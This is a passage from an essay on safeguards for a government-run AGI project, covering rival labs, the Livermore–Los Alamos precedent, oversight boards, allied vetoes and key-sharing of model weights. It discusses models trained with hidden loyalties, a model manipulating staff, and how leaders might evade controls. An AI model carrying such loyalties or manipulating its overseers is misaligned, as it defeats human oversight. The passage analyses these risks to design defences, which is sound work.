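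Suppose four labs are equally capable but all depend on the same government customer. The Pentagon supplied only a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue when Anthropic refused it. Had it supplied half, refusing might have bankrupted the company. A lab that sells the government nothing can still depend on it for export permission or for approval to build data centers. The four labs would keep their legal right to refuse but would have little reason to use it, and outsiders couldn't see their classified work.

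These four labs could still check one another on the government's behalf. Forethought recommends that the military buy autonomous weapons from several manufacturers and that those manufacturers use AI from different labs, because five robot makers that relied on one lab's AI could all inherit the same hidden loyalty. Buying from several labs would protect the president from a disloyal supplier, but would do little to protect anyone from a president whom all the suppliers wanted to please.

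The government could also run its own project and let private labs continue. It would no longer need the labs' consent, so their refusal to cooperate would matter only if the state project fell behind. Other checks would survive better. Researchers who left the project would have somewhere else to work, though secrecy rules would limit what they could reveal. Congress and newspapers could still buy strong AI from private labs instead of depending on the president for it. The labs would also employ experts who could judge the government's claims about its own systems.

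Private developers that are allowed to continue still need computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would effectively ban private competitors without nationalizing them. Lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far without approval from Congress or the courts. A law meant to preserve private rivals would therefore need to guarantee them chips and electricity, or limit how much the state project could take.

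The state could own two competing labs. Each could have the clearance and skill to examine the other's work, so they might spot misuse more easily than private competitors can. But the president could replace both directors, and neither lab could refuse him or turn to another customer.

| Arrangement | Comparable capability | Independence from the state | Power to refuse | Visibility | Checks that survive |
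|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private lab a year ahead | No | Yes, unless the government compels it | Strong | Poor | Refusal, plus the lab's staff, board and investors |
| Four labs with the same government customer | Yes | Weak | Weak | Poor for classified work | Technical checks on each other |
| One state project, with private rivals | Only if rivals can get enough chips | Rivals only | Rivals only, and of little use | Poor for the state project | Exit, some detection and perhaps a counterweight |
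| Two state labs | Yes | None | None | Good between the labs, poor for the public | Technical checks on each other |

### Livermore and Los Alamos

The United States has owned two competing nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952. The second began with a dispute over how to respond to the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. President Truman approved the work in January 1950, but Teller thought Los Alamos, the first laboratory, was not pursuing it hard enough.

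*The Second Weapons Lab* (Physics and History, 2020) describes how an assistant secretary of defense told Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that he wanted a second laboratory. Secretary of State Dean Acheson supported the idea. Livermore's historian, Hacker (1993), also gives practical reasons in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*. Lawrence was already building a huge particle accelerator at a disused naval air station in Livermore, California, and a group of young Berkeley physicists had impressed the commission with their measurements of a 1951 nuclear test.

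So officials created Livermore to get better weapons sooner, not to keep watch on Los Alamos. A second lab also made it harder for Los Alamos to slow down, had it wanted to. Teller's complaint looks unfair in hindsight, because Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen device in November 1952, about two months after Livermore opened.

The competition served officials' purpose well. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) counts more than 50 formal design contests during the Cold War. Livermore's first designs failed, but in 1956 Teller promised the navy a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile within five years. It would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing warhead that powerful. The navy deployed it in 1960, according to Bartman's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023), an article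 published by Los Alamos. The contests also led to safer warheads, including some with explosives less likely to go off by accident.

None of this restrained the government. The same federal agency supplied most of both labs' money, and the University of California managed both. Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* finds that military demand, support from Congress and an informal rule against duplicating work shaped what each lab did. The labs could also act together when they had a common interest. In 1978 both directors urged President Carter not to pursue a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have ended much of the labs' work.

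Teller said the labs needed each other "to keep each other honest", and on technical questions they sometimes did. In the 1980s Livermore worked on a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to fire X-rays at Soviet missiles. In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, that a single device the size of an executive desk could "potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force". According to the National Academies, Los Alamos showed that the laser was infeasible.

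But Livermore's management had discouraged a correction from inside the lab. Roy Woodruff, who ran its weapons work, drafted a letter telling Nitze that such a weapon was very unlikely, but the lab's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). Woodruff briefed Nitze in person instead, and resigned from his post later that year. He was an imperfect whistleblower, because GAO found that he and other Livermore officials had made many similar claims, and the lab's scientists disagreed about how accurate the claims were. Doubts also came from within Livermore, not only from Los Alamos. GAO (1986) reported that Livermore's own scientists had questioned some of the test data.

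The public heard about Woodruff's objections because opponents of the missile defense program released the details. Energy Secretary John Herrington, whose department funded both labs, then warned weapons scientists against arguing in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he said. Competition within the state could correct a bad technical claim, but the owner of both labs still had a reason to keep the argument private.

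The US nuclear weapons labs check each other more thoroughly now than they did during the Cold War, when a test explosion usually settled whether a design worked. Since testing stopped in 1992, they have reviewed each other's weapons every year, and they keep their simulation software separate so that they can compare results. AI developers have no decisive test for hidden loyalties in a model either, so two state labs could usefully copy this system. It might catch a director who secretly trained a model to obey him, but it would be much less useful if the president openly ordered both labs to make their models obey him.

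### Rules and overseers inside a single project

A safeguard depends on a president's goodwill if the project would carry on as before without it, but he has a reason to keep it if removing it would stop the project. Most proposals for a safer national project contain both kinds of safeguard.

Forethought's coup report recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government goes ahead anyway, the report recommends a partnership with companies over outright nationalization, with several organizations selling access to the resulting models. Congress, the courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project. Formal rules would forbid using its AI for a politician's or party's gain, and no single official could make too many decisions alone.

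The report adds technical controls meant to stop even the project's leaders from tampering with a model. Separate teams would handle different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and nobody could use a version without safeguards unless others approved. The project would also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store copies in several places. This would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty trained into the model before the project took the fingerprint. Auditors would need the training data and code to detect such a loyalty.

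The report accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these controls. Its best reply is that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would take an easy chance but would not spend years dismantling safeguards to create one. The report also argues that controls which add little burden are harder to remove, because a leader cannot plausibly complain that they slow the work. Since nobody knows who will control the most powerful AI, even ambitious politicians have a reason to agree on limits in advance.

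The report's case for relying on contracts looks weaker since the Anthropic dispute. It argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own, but the Pentagon could still punish and replace Anthropic. A fully state-owned project would have no independent supplier to insist on the terms.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI, but she proposes that Congress strengthen oversight by creating a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. A centralized project would need the board's approval before training a larger model or using a new one internally, and the most consequential decisions would require a supermajority. Her proposal is partly based on the board that advises on safety at nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members, all confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. That board's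 recommendations are not binding, so the one she proposes would be considerably more powerful.

She would also let any technical employee halt a training run in an emergency. A designated colleague who had no contact with the model would carry out the request, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having someone else argue it. A special inspector general with AI expertise would examine how well the project managed its risks.

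After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the board's members and the inspector general. The project could continue without an inspector general. But if board members needed Senate confirmation, firing them would stop major training runs until the Senate confirmed replacements, as under a quorum rule. The president could still ignore the law, and then the check would depend on whether the people running the computers obeyed him.

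The larger problem is that Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge technical safety, not how the government used a model. She leaves the risk of concentrated power out of her proposal. A president who wanted to use a reliable, obedient model against his critics could get the board's approval without deceiving it. The board's power to halt training would not stop him either, because he could use a model the project had already finished. Congress could also let the board veto particular uses, but that would give a few experts a say over military strategy, which Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately avoids.

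### A state monopoly on pretraining

The government might instead take over only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The state project would also test models for catastrophic risks and do any further training needed for its own safety work and AI research. More than five private companies would adapt the models, turn them into products and sell them. The law would forbid the project to do this commercial work, so it could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying.

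This arrangement would end the domestic race to pretrain larger models but keep competition for customers. It would also give outside experts daily experience with the state's models, which should help them notice strange behavior. But every company would start from the same model. If someone had hidden a loyalty in that model and the companies' own training did not remove it, customers who switched suppliers would still get a product with the same loyalty. The state would also have each new model before the companies did, including the version that could do AI research.

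A president's ability to end this arrangement would depend on what the companies received. If they had only remote access to a model on government computers, he could cut them off at once. If they held copies of the weights, they could keep running their existing models but not train the next generation. Giving copies to five companies would make the weights easier for spies to steal, which is one of the dangers a takeover is supposed to reduce. But the companies, and any customers who depended on them, would have a commercial interest in defending the arrangement.

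### Allies who could withdraw

Some proposals rely on foreign governments to restrain the US government. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and leading companies, similar to the program that built the F-35 fighter. The US government would make the decisions. Allies and companies would share the costs, receive information and give advice, and could withdraw if they objected.

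In Belfield's judgment, this partnership would be less prone to misuse than a private project, and a purely national project would be the most prone. He reasons that a president would find it hard to use the project secretly if several governments knew when it was training models and had to justify the expense to their own voters. Allies could also withhold resources the project needs. Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean companies supply much of what the United States needs to obtain advanced chips, and other allies have skilled researchers or cheap electricity.

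The main computers, however, would be on American soil, and American agencies would guard them. Allies who withdrew could refuse to supply the next generation of chips, but they could not take back the current one. Their influence would therefore be greatest while the project was being built and smallest just after it produced a decisive capability. The East Asian allies also rely on American military protection, so leaving would be dangerous. Companies might have even less freedom to leave, since Belfield's plan could eventually reserve the most advanced chips for the partnership.

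The 1943 Quebec Agreement, which Forethought's coup report mentions as a model for sharing decisions between countries, is a discouraging precedent. In it, the United States promised Britain not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without British consent. After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped most sharing of atomic information with Britain. Britain gave up its right to consent in 1948, less than five years after the agreement, once the United States could make bombs without British help.

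### Allies who could block

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes giving allies more than a right to leave. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five other founders.

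MacAskill expects a group of democracies to demand checks because each will fear domination by the others. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, and one who does is less likely to control a group. This is a good reason to expect the other members to resist an American attempt to dominate them. It is less clear that foreign leaders would risk the alliance to protect the president's domestic critics, although the draft treaty says the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

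The draft treaty reproduced in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* could let the United States make every major decision alone. It requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the founders' separate agreement. The United States would own 52 percent of the shares, the other founders 15 percent and countries in good standing 10 percent. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies could not vote. Until other countries bought some of that 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares could carry votes. If the treaty counted only those shares, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two thirds. Restoring the requirement for the founders' separate agreement would prevent the United States from deciding alone.

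Votes are useful only while the United States respects them, so MacAskill adds physical controls. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. The project would also encrypt the weights so that unlocking them required at least six of the nine founders.

One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. For a threshold of six, the project would choose a polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder a different point on its curve. Any six points are enough to work out the polynomial and therefore the key, but five give no information about the key. The United States and four allies therefore could not unlock the weights without another founder.

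Encryption that requires the founders' keys would be much harder to remove than a rule, because a president could not create a missing key by giving an order. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. If the founders unlocked a model for ordinary use in an American data center, the president might seize a working copy and no longer need their keys. Special hardware could make this harder, and MacAskill proposes the encryption only if it proves technically feasible.

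The shutdown switches might help at that point, but he doubts the United States would accept them. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy those chips if another country broke the agreement. American officials might find that easier to accept because the United States would keep its own chips intact. For the same reason, it would do much less to stop a president who had seized the model.

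The plan also has a precedent in Intelsat, an international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Member countries had votes in proportion to how much they used the network, and COMSAT, a private company the US government had established, managed it for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. But its partners never had to stop an American president from using the network to seize power, so the precedent doesn't show that partners in an AI project could do so.

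MacAskill's plan might leave some private competition in place. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations, which is over ten times what Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took. Labs with efficient methods could therefore stay close to the frontier without permission, unless the project lowered the threshold, as the draft treaty allows. A president who wanted to remove private rivals might find other members willing to help, since the plan is meant to give the project a monopoly for at least a short time.
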